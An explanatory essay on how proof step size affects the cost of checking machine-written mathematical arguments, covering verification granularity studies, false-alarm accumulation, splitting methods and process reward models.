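# Step size and the cost of checking a machine-written argument

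## What it costs to check an argument

An argument is a series of claims offered in support of a conclusion, and checking it means working out whether the claims do support the conclusion. Mathematical proof is the strictest case and the one researchers have studied most. Computer scientists have proved theorems about how little of a proof a verifier needs to read, and education researchers have watched students and mathematicians read proofs. The same argument can be easy or hard to check depending on how its author writes it down. For instance, the author can ask the reader to accept more or less in each line, and can put the support for a line nearby or much earlier in the text.

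This used to concern mainly referees and teachers. It now concerns more people because AI systems can write arguments faster than anyone can read them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 open problems, written by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that about half of its output was unverified at release.

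The best supported count of results in the release is 372, though some reports give 377. The lower figure appears in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), in Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), and in *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of 38 of the release's "families" of related papers. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, attributes the figure of 377 to Quanta Magazine. Somebody may have read the numbering of the families as a count, though this is a guess based on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's index of part of the release, in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), where the family numbers go as high as 376 with apparent gaps.

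### Steps, readers and error rates

A *step* is a unit of an argument that the checker accepts or rejects as a whole. It need not be a sentence. A mathematician may treat half a page of routine algebra as one step, while a computer may need dozens of steps to verify a single equality. *Granularity* is how much inference each step contains. Fine steps contain less inference than coarse ones.

A *bounded reader* is a person or model that checks with limited time, memory and skill. Every actual reader is bounded, but the term is useful because a reader with unlimited time could ignore the written proof and search for a new one. *Checking cost* is the time or computation a bounded reader needs to reach a stated error rate. The definition includes the error rate because otherwise someone could achieve a very low checking cost by approving every manuscript after ten seconds without checking anything.

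Checking has *completeness* to the extent that the reader accepts correct arguments, and *soundness* to the extent that the reader rejects incorrect ones, even those written to persuade. A reader who approves everything has perfect completeness and no soundness. Soundness is usually harder to achieve because, while an honest author's mistakes fall more or less anywhere, an author who wants a false conclusion to pass will put the bad step where this particular reader is least likely to look. A good record of catching honest mistakes is therefore weak evidence that a reader will catch planted errors.

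Suppose, using invented figures, that a referee who spends an hour reading a manuscript has a 20% chance of missing a given error. If each reading were independent, a second hour would reduce the miss rate to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and a third to 0.8%. But a person who has read past a mistake once will probably read past it again, so reaching 4% is likely to take more than one extra hour, or else a second referee.

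A writer and a checker together have *checkability* if they are complete and sound and checking takes little work. Researchers who train models for checkability define it more formally. *Legibility* is how well a given reader can follow an argument and spot its errors.

### One theorem at three granularities

A small example is the theorem that 8 divides n² − 1 if n is odd. When n = 7, n² − 1 is 48, which is 6 × 8.

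In the coarsest version, the whole argument is a single step that states the theorem. A schoolchild can try 3, 5, 7 and 9, get 8, 24, 48 and 80, and be fairly convinced, though no number of trials covers every odd number. A mathematician accepts the claim within seconds by proving it mentally, for example by noting that an odd number leaves remainder 1, 3, 5 or 7 on division by 8, and that the squares 1, 9, 25 and 49 all leave remainder 1. The mathematician has then solved the problem rather than checked someone else's solution. A proof-checking program will not accept the bare statement unless someone also supplies a proof or a procedure for finding one.

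The next version has three steps:

1. Since n is odd, n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k.
2. So n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1).
3. One of k and k + 1 is even.

A schoolchild who can multiply out brackets can check step 2: (2k + 1)² is 4k² + 4k + 1, and taking away 1 leaves 4k² + 4k. But the text stops short of the conclusion. The reader has to add that k(k + 1) is even, because an even number times any whole number is even, and that four times an even number is a multiple of 8. A mathematician will hardly notice the omission, but for the schoolchild these unwritten steps may be the hardest part of the proof, with no text to check. A computer also needs the omission filled in, though modern proof software has routines that can handle the algebra of step 2 unaided.

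The finest version justifies every rewrite. Step 2 alone turns into something like this:

| Expression | Justification |
|---|---|
| (2k + 1)² − 1 | starting point |
| (2k + 1)(2k + 1) − 1 | definition of squaring |
| (2k(2k + 1) + 1(2k + 1)) − 1 | distributive law |
| ((2k·2k + 2k·1) + (1·2k + 1·1)) − 1 | distributive law, twice |
| ((2k·2k + 2k) + (2k + 1)) − 1 | multiplying by 1 changes nothing |
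| (4k² + 4k + 1) − 1 | regrouping and collecting terms |
| 4k² + 4k | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 4k(k + 1) | distributive law, in reverse |

Even this is abbreviated, since "regrouping" stands for several separate uses of the associative and commutative laws. Step 3 also gets longer. The writer must first prove that every whole number k has the form 2j or 2j + 1. If k = 2j, then n² − 1 = 8j(2j + 1), and if k = 2j + 1, then n² − 1 = 8(2j + 1)(j + 1). In both cases n² − 1 is 8 times a whole number, which is what "8 divides n² − 1" means.

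The finest version suits the computer best and the mathematician worst. The computer can check it in a moment because its kernel (the small trusted program that does the checking) only has to match each line against a rule. A patient schoolchild with a list of the laws of arithmetic could check it the same way, and might well finish without being able to say what the proof was about. The mathematician would find it tedious and would probably start skimming, which makes errors easy to miss.

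### Three jobs that go by the name of checking

Checking an argument can mean deciding whether the conclusion is right, finding the first error, or understanding why the conclusion holds. A reader can do any one of these without doing the other two.

Suppose a careless writer ends the three-step proof with "k is even, so 8 divides 4k(k + 1)". The conclusion is still true, and a reader can confirm it by checking the four remainders without noticing the mistake. Someone who graded the proof only by its conclusion would therefore give it full marks. A reader looking for the first error has to stop at the last line, because n = 3 gives k = 1, which is odd.

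The first error is the one that matters, because later lines may follow correctly from a false one and there is little point in marking them. Readers can also use its location to work out what else may be wrong. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after its October release because of a sign error. Retraction Watch reported that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted another 14 proofs that had needed repairs, a rate they regard as normal for research mathematics. Nobody can tell whether a proof is repairable without knowing where it fails.

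A reader can check a proof without understanding why the theorem is true. The remainder test fully proves the odd-square theorem, but it doesn't show why the divisor is 8. Factoring n² − 1 as (n − 1)(n + 1) does. When n is odd, the factors are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4 and their product is a multiple of 8. A reader who has seen this can extend the result without help. One of the three consecutive numbers n − 1, n and n + 1 is a multiple of 3, so if n is odd and not a multiple of 3, then 24 divides n² − 1.

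A much larger example came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. There was no readable paper; Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, as Torres recounts, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the code proves the library's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. This settled whether the conclusion was right but did not explain why.

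How much this matters depends on what the reader wants the theorem for. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) treats verification as one stage, alongside clear exposition and the slow work by which other mathematicians absorb a result. He would call a proof incomplete if no human could properly explain it, even after formal verification. That is a view about the purpose of mathematics, and an engineer who only needs to rely on a theorem could reasonably reject it. An estimate of the effort of checking therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it covers verification alone or also the work of explaining and understanding the proof.

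### Reasoning traces and write-ups

A checker also needs to know whether a text is a *reasoning trace*, which a model produces while working towards an answer, or a *write-up*, which is the argument it delivers to the reader. The two can differ a great deal. In a trace for the odd-square theorem, a model might try n = 3, 5 and 7, observe that the results are all multiples of 8, start on a proof by induction, abandon it, substitute n = 2k + 1, get the algebra wrong and then correct it. The write-up is three lines long. A false line in the write-up is an error in the argument, but one in the trace may do no harm, since the model may have dropped it later.

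OpenAI's releases show that several people and stages can separate the model's reasoning from what readers see. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers an earlier batch from August 2026, describes a model finding the arguments, people working with the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then translating each argument into Lean. Each result also came with an account of how the proof had come together. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the model wrote this account afterwards, reconstructing it from reasoning that OpenAI did not publish. The October release has ten similar documents. OpenAI calls them summaries of the model's reasoning in its announcement but files them as reasoning traces in its repository, a label that Leech and colleagues call spurious. They are right to object, because a summary written afterwards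 can leave out false starts, and a reader cannot tell from the summary which ones are missing.

Tao observes that in human proofs, the author tends to leave signs of which parts were hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and these warn the reader to slow down. A heavily polished machine-written proof may have no such signs. Worse, in Tao's experience AI-written proofs often dwell on trivialities and pass quickly over the most novel part of the argument, so the steps are largest where the reader needs the most help.

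### Why checking can be easier than solving

For some problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A person looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 can divide by each prime in turn, but will fail 22 times before reaching 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. A Sudoku may take an hour of trial and error to solve, but checking a finished grid only requires confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once and that the original clues are unchanged. The P versus NP question in computer science is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

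These cases take little work to check because the test is fixed in advance. The checker knows how many inspections there will be, none of them takes any skill, and persuasive writing doesn't affect the result. But a finished grid shows only that the puzzle has a solution. To check that the solution is unique, a reader would need a different and usually longer argument.

An argument in prose has no such fixed test. "It is easy to see that" may cover one line of algebra or a month's work, and the reader has to try it to find out which. If the author has left out enough, the reader must find the missing argument, and checking becomes solving, as it did for the mathematician given only the assertion about odd squares. A failed check is also ambiguous. Two 7s in one row prove a Sudoku grid wrong, but a gap that a reader cannot fill may be the author's fault or the reader's. A reader who is strict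 about such gaps will therefore reject some good proofs, and a more generous reader will accept some bad ones.

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians challenged AI systems to prove ten lemmas from their own current research, in a project called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, experts eventually judged about five of OpenAI's ten solutions correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six from another AI system, Aletheia.

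Longer arguments are harder to check, and this was true before machines wrote any of them. In 2013 the mathematician Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* dates its formal verification to November 2026, thirteen years after the announcement. Helfgott could answer for his proof, but that is not always so when a machine writes one. Tao notes that the online database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many of them are probably correct, but there are a substantial number that no expert has volunteered to vouch for, and some submitters have said that they are not qualified to judge.

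Formal proofs save readers some of this work, but only for the results that have them. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean certificates for 42% of the October results, and Quanta Magazine later put the share at about a third. For the rest, readers had only the prose and a warning in OpenAI's repository, quoted by Fortnow, that some of the unformalized results "could have issues".

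## Step size and total checking time

The time it takes to check a proof written only in prose depends partly on how much the writer puts in each step. Small steps are quick to check, but there are more of them. With large steps, the reader has to work out more of the argument.

### An illustrative cost model

Suppose an argument contains L elementary inferences and the writer puts s of them in each step, which makes L/s steps. The reader spends a fixed time a on every step, finding what it relies on and deciding whether to accept it, plus a time b·s² filling in whatever the step leaves out. The square reflects an assumption that gaps get harder to fill faster than they grow. Total checking time is then

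T(s) = (L/s)(a + b·s²) = L(a/s + b·s).

As steps get larger, a/s falls and b·s rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at s = √(a/b). This is only an illustration, and the numbers that follow are invented.

With L = 120, a = 20 seconds and b = 5 seconds, the best step size is 2. For a reader who fills gaps four times as fast, b is 1.25 seconds and the best step size is 4.

| Inferences per step | Number of steps | Time for the weaker reader (b = 5) | Time for the stronger reader (b = 1.25) |
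|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 50 minutes | 43 minutes |
| 2 | 60 | 40 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 4 | 30 | 50 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 6 | 20 | 67 minutes | 22 minutes |

The stronger reader checks the coarser 20-step version faster than the 60-step version. The weaker reader takes much longer on the 20-step version than on the 60-step version.

A step size slightly off the best one adds little checking time, and half or double the best size adds 25%. One version can therefore serve both readers fairly well. With three inferences to a step, the weaker reader needs 43 minutes instead of 40, and the stronger one needs 21 instead of 20.

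There is a best step size only if the time to fill a gap grows as the square of its size, or something like it. If the time were proportional to the gap's size, total time would be L(a/s + b), which keeps falling as s grows, and the best proof would be one giant step. At the other extreme, *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monkey typing at random while a perfect checker looks at the text every so many characters. With a 26-letter alphabet, the monkey needs 26 attempts on average to get past a checker that looks after every letter, and 17,576 if it looks after every third. Human readers presumably fall in between, since they fill gaps by knowing what usually comes next.

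Models that write out their reasoning show a similar pattern. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) reports that within the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, larger and better models settled on shorter chains of reasoning, while harder problems needed longer ones. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also concludes that the best length shrinks as models become more capable. Both results concern how models write reasoning, so they are only suggestive about how readers check it.

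### How false alarms add up

The model so far describes a reader who never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that the reader wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps, independently of one another, and rejects the whole argument if any step fails. The reader then accepts a correct argument of n steps with probability 0.99ⁿ, and so rejects a correct 60-step proof about 45% of the time and a correct 20-step proof about 18% of the time. To reject a correct 60-step proof only 5% of the time, the reader would have to wrongly reject only one in about 1,170 sound steps.

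This seems to favour coarse steps only if the error rate stays at 1% as the steps grow. A reader who wrongly rejects 3% of steps that are three times as large will reject a correct 20-step proof about 46% of the time, which is no better than with the smaller steps.

Missed errors don't add up in the same way, because a flawed proof with one bad step has only one error to catch, however many sound steps surround it. A reader who raises many false alarms will also reject many flawed proofs for the wrong reason. A high rejection rate on flawed proofs is therefore weak evidence of skill unless the reader has to say where the error is.

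Because false alarms accumulate over a proof, a second look at every objection can be worthwhile. Suppose the second look dismisses nine in ten false alarms but also one in ten real errors. The reader then rejects a correct 60-step proof about 6% of the time instead of 45%, while the chance of catching a single bad step falls by only a tenth.

A reader's errors are unlikely to be independent across repeated checks, as with a referee who rereads a manuscript. A reader who lacks some background knowledge will object to the same step every time.

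### Checking while a model is still writing

Two studies varied how often a verifier model scores a solution during a search. In this kind of search, a generator model proposes several ways to continue a solution, the verifier scores them, and the program continues from the best. Chen and colleagues used verifiers trained to score partial solutions and had them score the work after every g steps, where a step was any block of text between blank lines. Setting g = 1 gives beam search, which discards weak attempts at every step. Setting g to the length of the solution gives best-of-N sampling, in which the verifier scores only finished solutions.

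The best interval between checks depended on the generator. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the strong generator Qwen2.5-Math-7B did best with a check every three steps, peaking about 4% above its result with a check at every step. It reached roughly 88% accuracy with a quarter of the computing needed to reach 87.5% with a check at every step. Llama-3.2-3B, a weaker model without special training in mathematics, did best with a check at every step. A medium-strength generator did best with a check every two steps and worse with one every four.

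Many of the extra checks gave the search very little information. More than half the time, the verifier's score changed by less than 1% of its range over two steps. A blank line marks a break in the layout, and the text between two of them may not contain a complete thought that a checker can judge.

The evidence on whether harder problems need more frequent checks is mixed. Among the MATH problems, the harder levels did. But on AIME, a more difficult competition, all three pairs of models tended to do better with sparser checks once they had enough computing power. Chen and colleagues suggest that a wider search may help more on AIME, or that the verifier's step scores may be less reliable there. The second explanation would fit the way false alarms add up, since an unreliable checker does more damage the more often it intervenes.

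They then chose g for each difficulty level and budget using a separate set of problems. With 64 attempts per question, this gave 90.1% accuracy on MATH-500, against 87.0% for beam search, with about half the computation. These figures count correct final answers, and changing g also changes which solutions the generator writes, so they are only indirect evidence about how finely someone should check a finished proof.

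Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026), in *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, try to derive the best checking frequency from theory. Their framework, GRACE, starts from a fixed computing budget. Finer checks use more of that budget, which leaves room for fewer candidate solutions in the search. From this they derive a threshold budget below which coarse checking is better and above which fine checking is better.

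The derivation assumes that the verifier's accuracy always rises as checking gets finer. The result depends heavily on this assumption, because it rules out the case in which extra checks cause enough false alarms to make the overall verdict worse. In GRACE, the only drawback of finer checking is having fewer candidates to choose from.

The experiments don't show the threshold clearly either. On easy MATH-500 problems, scoring whole solutions beat scoring every step at both a low budget (88.3% to 85.7%) and a high one (89.7% to 87.4%). On hard problems, scoring every step did better at both the low budget (43.8% to 41.2%) and the high one (63.1% to 55.4%). Which method did better depended on difficulty, and the budget affected only the margin, although Krasniqi and colleagues write that scoring every step wins at high budgets whatever the difficulty. The two scorers were also different models,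 so step size was not the only thing that varied.

The theory has another problem. Krasniqi and colleagues call one of their variables difficulty but define it as the chance that a random attempt is correct. Taken literally, their theorem implies that fine checking becomes worthwhile at lower budgets on easier problems, which is the opposite of what one would expect from their results.

Their method of adapting the step size to each problem did score higher than any fixed setting, with 78.5% on MATH-500 against 76.1% for the best alternative. On AIME it scored 36.7% against 33.3%, a difference of only one problem out of 30.

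### Splitting up a finished proof

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to a referee's, because its checkers read complete proofs. One detected error is enough to reject a proof. The simplest version of the method checks the whole proof several times. Another divides it into chunks of at most k lines and checks each one. The progressive version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof after any round that finds an error. Three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks, and a minimum chunk size limits how finely the proof is divided.

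On 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad problems, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of the correct proofs when it read each proof once. Its combined score implies that it caught about 66% of the flawed ones. With progressive checking it accepted 85.0% and caught 81.6%.

Progressive checking used only 2.4 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as a single reading, because the early rounds catch the obvious errors. Reading the whole proof twelve times used twelve times as many tokens as a single reading and scored only slightly higher, 0.87 against 0.85, on a measure that combines acceptance of correct proofs with detection of flawed ones. For the smaller model Qwen3-30B-A3B, progressive checking did slightly better than twelve readings and used less than a third of the tokens.

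Some of the rejections behind the fall in acceptance from 91.7% to 85.0% were correct. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected but the graders had marked correct. In 10 of them, the splitting procedure had helped the model find a critical error that the graders had missed. In 6 the model had found a minor fault, and in 4 its objection was nonsense. With the same procedure, 18 of 20 objections from the weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B were nonsense.

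Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, used a stricter procedure on 21 attempted solutions to First Proof problems, 11 valid and 10 flawed. For each step, an AI agent had to write out a fuller derivation and list separately what it took from earlier in the proof, from outside literature and from routine background. The agent could pass a step only if every outside result had a proof or a precise citation, and it accepted a proof only if every step passed. A checker got credit for a flawed proof only if it rejected the proof and identified an offending step.

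| Checker (average of three runs) | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs caught (of 10) | Total correct (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof, with instructions to be strict | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Checking in small pieces did better than reading the whole proof. But the agent, with its elaborate bookkeeping, judged no more proofs correctly than plain sentence-by-sentence reading did. The agent caught one more flawed proof but accepted one fewer valid proof. Someone mainly worried about accepting false proofs would prefer the agent, though a difference of one proof is hardly evidence that the result would hold elsewhere. Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right when the prompt just asked for any flaws or nontrivial gaps, but suspects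 that Google had tuned the model on public discussion of these problems.

The agent rejected three valid proofs, all of which relied on unstated conventions. One concerned a group that specialists assume is linear, meaning that matrices can represent it, although the general definition doesn't require this. The other two took reciprocals of a matrix's diagonal entries. The problem required only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, which allows zeros on the diagonal, but experts assume that matrices of this kind have positive diagonals.

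The agent reached the same verdicts in all three runs. Its errors were therefore not independent, unlike those in the 1% calculation, and running it again would not have removed them. More information helped in one case, where the agent accepted the proof about the group when given a reference solution and the problem's initial conditions.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a set of tests for writing and checking advanced proofs, includes similar cases. One checker rejected a valid stability argument because it used a standard approximation without rederiving it. Another rejected a proof for building the Borel sets, a standard family of sets of real numbers, from closed intervals instead of open ones, although both give the same family.

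### When isolating a step causes false alarms

In Sun's cases the missing assumption was nowhere in the proof, so dividing the text differently would not have supplied it. A premise can also be in the proof but missing from the piece the checker sees. In the odd-square proof, for example, the line n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1) is false for most values of n and k, so a checker who sees only that line is right to reject it. Given the premise n = 2k + 1, the checker can confirm the line with a little algebra.

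Finer checking helps most when the error is local and the checker has the premises needed to judge it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an olympiad solution. The writer showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative, and later treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since {1, −2} satisfies the condition and contains numbers of both signs. The two passages were far enough apart that a reader could easily have missed the error, but a checker caught it when given them side by side.

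Barkallah and colleagues have a model rewrite a proof as blocks that each state their premises and conclusion, then check each block separately. They tested the method on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 machine-written solutions to competition problems. Over eight runs, it raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof than judging the whole text and found about as many of the real errors. Checking the original steps one at a time gave worse results than the full method, whether or not the checker could see the rest of the solution. Judging the rewritten proof in a single pass worked better than judging the original, which suggests that stating the premises helps even when the blocks aren't checked separately.

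Checking each step separately misses some errors. Every step can be correct in a proof that establishes only one direction of an "if and only if", or that gives a good construction when the question asked for the best possible one, so someone also has to compare the whole argument with the question.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents OSVerify, a system designed with both kinds of error in mind. OSVerify divides a solution into halves and quarters, and a model looks for errors in the whole and in each part. The model always receives the full problem and solution, even when it is checking only a quarter. It may report that the solution is incomplete only when it is checking the whole, because a fragment nearly always looks incomplete. A separate check then determines whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate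 the solution.

The aim is to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while wrongly rejecting no more than a fixed share of the valid ones. Nie and colleagues call this one-sided verification. They argue that valid solutions to hard problems are rare, so rejecting one is worse than asking an expert to read a few more invalid ones.

They compared OSVerify with a voting method, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the checker for both. In the voting method, the model judges the whole solution 16 times and rejects it if enough verdicts are negative. The table gives the share of invalid solutions each method rejected when it could wrongly reject at most 5% of valid ones.

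| Test set | Voting on the whole solution | OSVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition problems | 38.4% | 70.4% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% |
| First Proof problems | 35.9% | 58.0% |

Rejecting a solution for even one negative verdict out of 16 mostly failed this test. On the Putnam and First Proof sets, it rejected too many valid solutions to meet even a 10% limit. This is compatible with the good results Huang and colleagues report for their version of the rule. Accepting 85% of correct proofs is reasonable if both kinds of mistake matter equally, but it means rejecting 15%, which is far above a 5% limit.

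The figures in the table somewhat overstate how well both methods perform, because Nie and colleagues set the rejection thresholds using the test solutions. In a fairer trial, they set the thresholds using 100 other valid Putnam solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones, while voting rejected no solutions.

Most of the benefit of splitting was reached with quarters. Many Putnam solutions were too short to divide further, but the longer First Proof solutions could be split more finely. With stronger models, OSVerify also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the papers' main conclusions still held after the corrections.

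Nie and colleagues also added their second check to the self-contained blocks of Barkallah and colleagues. When they allowed no false rejections on Hard2Verify, voting on the blocks alone rejected none of the invalid solutions, and adding the second check raised this to 92.6%. When they allowed up to 5% false rejections, the rates were 89.6% without the second check and 94.4% with it. The set contained only 37 valid solutions, so a single valid solution that the block checker kept rejecting would be enough to explain the 0% rate.

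However, taking a second look at proposed errors uses many tokens. On Hard2Verify, OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per solution: 52,000 to divide the text, 44,000 to search for errors, and 92,000 to check the proposed errors. The model of total checking time at the start of this section leaves out this last stage, which takes more work as the number of false alarms grows. If smaller steps produce more false alarms, the best step size is larger than √(a/b).

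## Models trained to score single steps

Chen and colleagues guided their searches with models trained to score unfinished solutions. A *process reward model* scores the individual steps of a solution, while an *outcome reward model* gives the whole solution a single score. Researchers use process reward models to choose among several attempts at a problem, to steer a search, and to train other models. How well the scores work depends heavily on what the developers count as a step and as a good step.

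### From steps to scores

The developers start with a collection of solutions, usually written by a language model, and divide each into steps. They label every step 1 for good or 0 for bad and train a model to predict the labels. The model reads the problem, the earlier steps and the current step, and outputs a score r between 0 and 1. In a survey of the field, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the usual training loss. Each step with label y adds

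−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)].

A score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss if the step is good and about 2.3 if it is bad, so confident mistakes add the most loss. Some newer scorers write a critique of the step before giving a verdict. According to the survey, these often do better than scorers that output only a number, but they take longer to run.

To judge a whole solution, a program has to combine the step scores. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) describes two common ways to do this, taking the lowest score or multiplying all the scores together. If each step of a 20-step solution scores 0.95, the lowest score is 0.95 but the product is about 0.36. Merging the steps into pairs that also score 0.95 each would raise the product to about 0.60 without changing the argument. Taking the lowest score avoids this problem, but then a correct solution can be rejected because one step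 was wrongly given a low score.

The program marks the first step that scores below a threshold as the first error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5 and treats a solution as correct if no step scores below it.

### Where the labels come from

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, a dataset that Lightman and colleagues released in 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People marked more than 800,000 steps as positive, neutral or negative. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes such labels as the most faithful kind, but they take a lot of work to produce.

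Math-Shepherd, published soon afterwards, used no human labellers. A model writes several continuations from the end of each step, and the step's label depends on how many reach the known final answer. In one version, a step counts as good if at least one continuation succeeds. This rule is lenient, because even if each continuation has only a 10% chance of success, a step with eight continuations has about a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of being labelled good. The method also needs a final answer that a program can compare with the correct one, and proofs usually don't have such an answer.

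The third source of labels is a stronger model's judgement. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in worked solutions, had a stronger model write an analysis of each step, and trained their scorer to imitate those analyses. This works for any text the stronger model can read, but the scorer may also learn the stronger model's mistakes. Where the steps can be translated into formal logic, software can label them instead. Zheng and colleagues' survey describes FOVER, a system that does this with the programs Z3 and Isabelle.

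### How a wrong step gets a good label

Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The right answer is 47. The table shows a four-step solution and, using invented figures, how many of eight continuations from each step reach that answer.

| Step | Correct? | Successful continuations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 33 multiples of 3. | Yes | 7 of 8 |
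| 2. There are 20 multiples of 5, so 33 + 20 = 53 numbers are divisible by 3 or 5. | No | 6 of 8 |
| 3. But this counts the 6 multiples of 15 twice. | Yes | 8 of 8 |
| 4. So the answer is 53 − 6 = 47. | Yes | 8 of 8 |

Step 2 is false, because 15, 30 and four other numbers are in both groups. But most continuations correct the double counting, so the step gets a good label. If the label is the share of successful continuations, it is 0.75, only slightly below the 0.875 for the correct first step.

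A sound step can also get a poor label. A solution might start by testing all 100 numbers one at a time, which is valid, but if the model tends to lose count, few continuations will reach 47. Continuation labels therefore measure whether a step is promising for a particular model. A stronger model would recover from more errors, so more wrong steps would get good labels.

Someone searching for an answer may want promising steps, but someone checking a write-up needs to know whether each step is correct. A checker may also want to distinguish errors that ruin the argument from errors that don't. The labels in *AdvancedMathBench* mark the first fatal error separately from recoverable ones, which reviewers should mention but which need not invalidate the proof.

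Most scorers are given only the text up to the current step, so they can't take into account whether the solution later recovers. Zhang and colleagues' scorer, GPRM, is also given the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. In their analysis, a scorer without the later steps misplaced the first error in 37.6% of cases, and adding those steps reduced this to 15.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to detours that look like mistakes until the solution uses them. A person reading a finished argument can also look ahead. During a search, the later steps don't exist yet, so the program has to use extra computation to generate them.

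### Where a step should end

The simplest way to divide a solution into steps is at line breaks, but these, like the blank lines Chen and colleagues used, may not separate complete thoughts.

*AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides a text where the model that wrote it had low confidence in the next token, measured by the probability the model assigned to the token it picked. A step ends wherever this probability falls below a threshold, which is set so that about 2% of tokens end a step. In the mathematical training data, only 2.7% of the tokens that ended a step were line breaks, while about a fifth were inside mathematical expressions. In code, the method divided an average of 14.4 lines into 5.7 steps.

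It is unclear whether Liu and colleagues' way of dividing steps works better than dividing at line breaks. They had scorers choose the best of 64 attempts at each problem. Their Llama-based scorer reached 90.5% accuracy, compared with 88.7% for another group's Llama-based scorer applied at line breaks. Their Mistral-based scorer reached 85.8%, compared with 86.5% for Math-Shepherd, which is also based on Mistral and was applied at line breaks. The scorers had different training data, so these differences may have little to do with where the steps ended. When Liu and colleagues applied their own scorers at five random points instead, the Llama-based one reached 90.2% and the Mistral-based one 87.0%, which suggests that exactly where a scorer is applied doesn't matter much. A clearer advantage is that their training data took less than 70% as much computation to produce as the other groups'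 data.

Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) noticed that models often write several correct steps in a row that add nothing new. Their method, described in *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning*, trains a scorer first on merged neighbouring steps and then on the original steps. They tried merging two steps at a time with three training losses, two base models and two test sets. Accuracy in choosing among attempts rose in all 12 combinations, by 0.5 to 3.4 points, with a median gain of 1.1. Merging more steps at a time was less reliable. With one of the losses, merging four made no difference on one test set and did worse than no merging on the other.

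*Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained on single steps and on pairs of neighbouring steps. A pair is labelled good if its second step is good, regardless of the first, so steps 2 and 3 of the divisibility example would make a good pair because step 3 repairs the error. A pair is labelled bad if its second step is neutral, to discourage steps that make no progress. These labels, too, reflect more than correctness, because they reward recovery and progress.

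In one experiment, a scorer picked the best of several candidates for each step as a model wrote its solution. With 24 candidates, accuracy on PRM800K problems was 80.0% using the hierarchical model as the scorer and 57.7% using a scorer trained only on single steps. The single-step scorer did worse as the number of candidates grew, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad step that it overrates. The reported accuracies all look like multiples of 1/90, so the test may have had only 90 questions. The difference was smaller on MATH-500 (73.6% versus 68.8% with 512 candidates) and under one point on the easier GSM8K problems.

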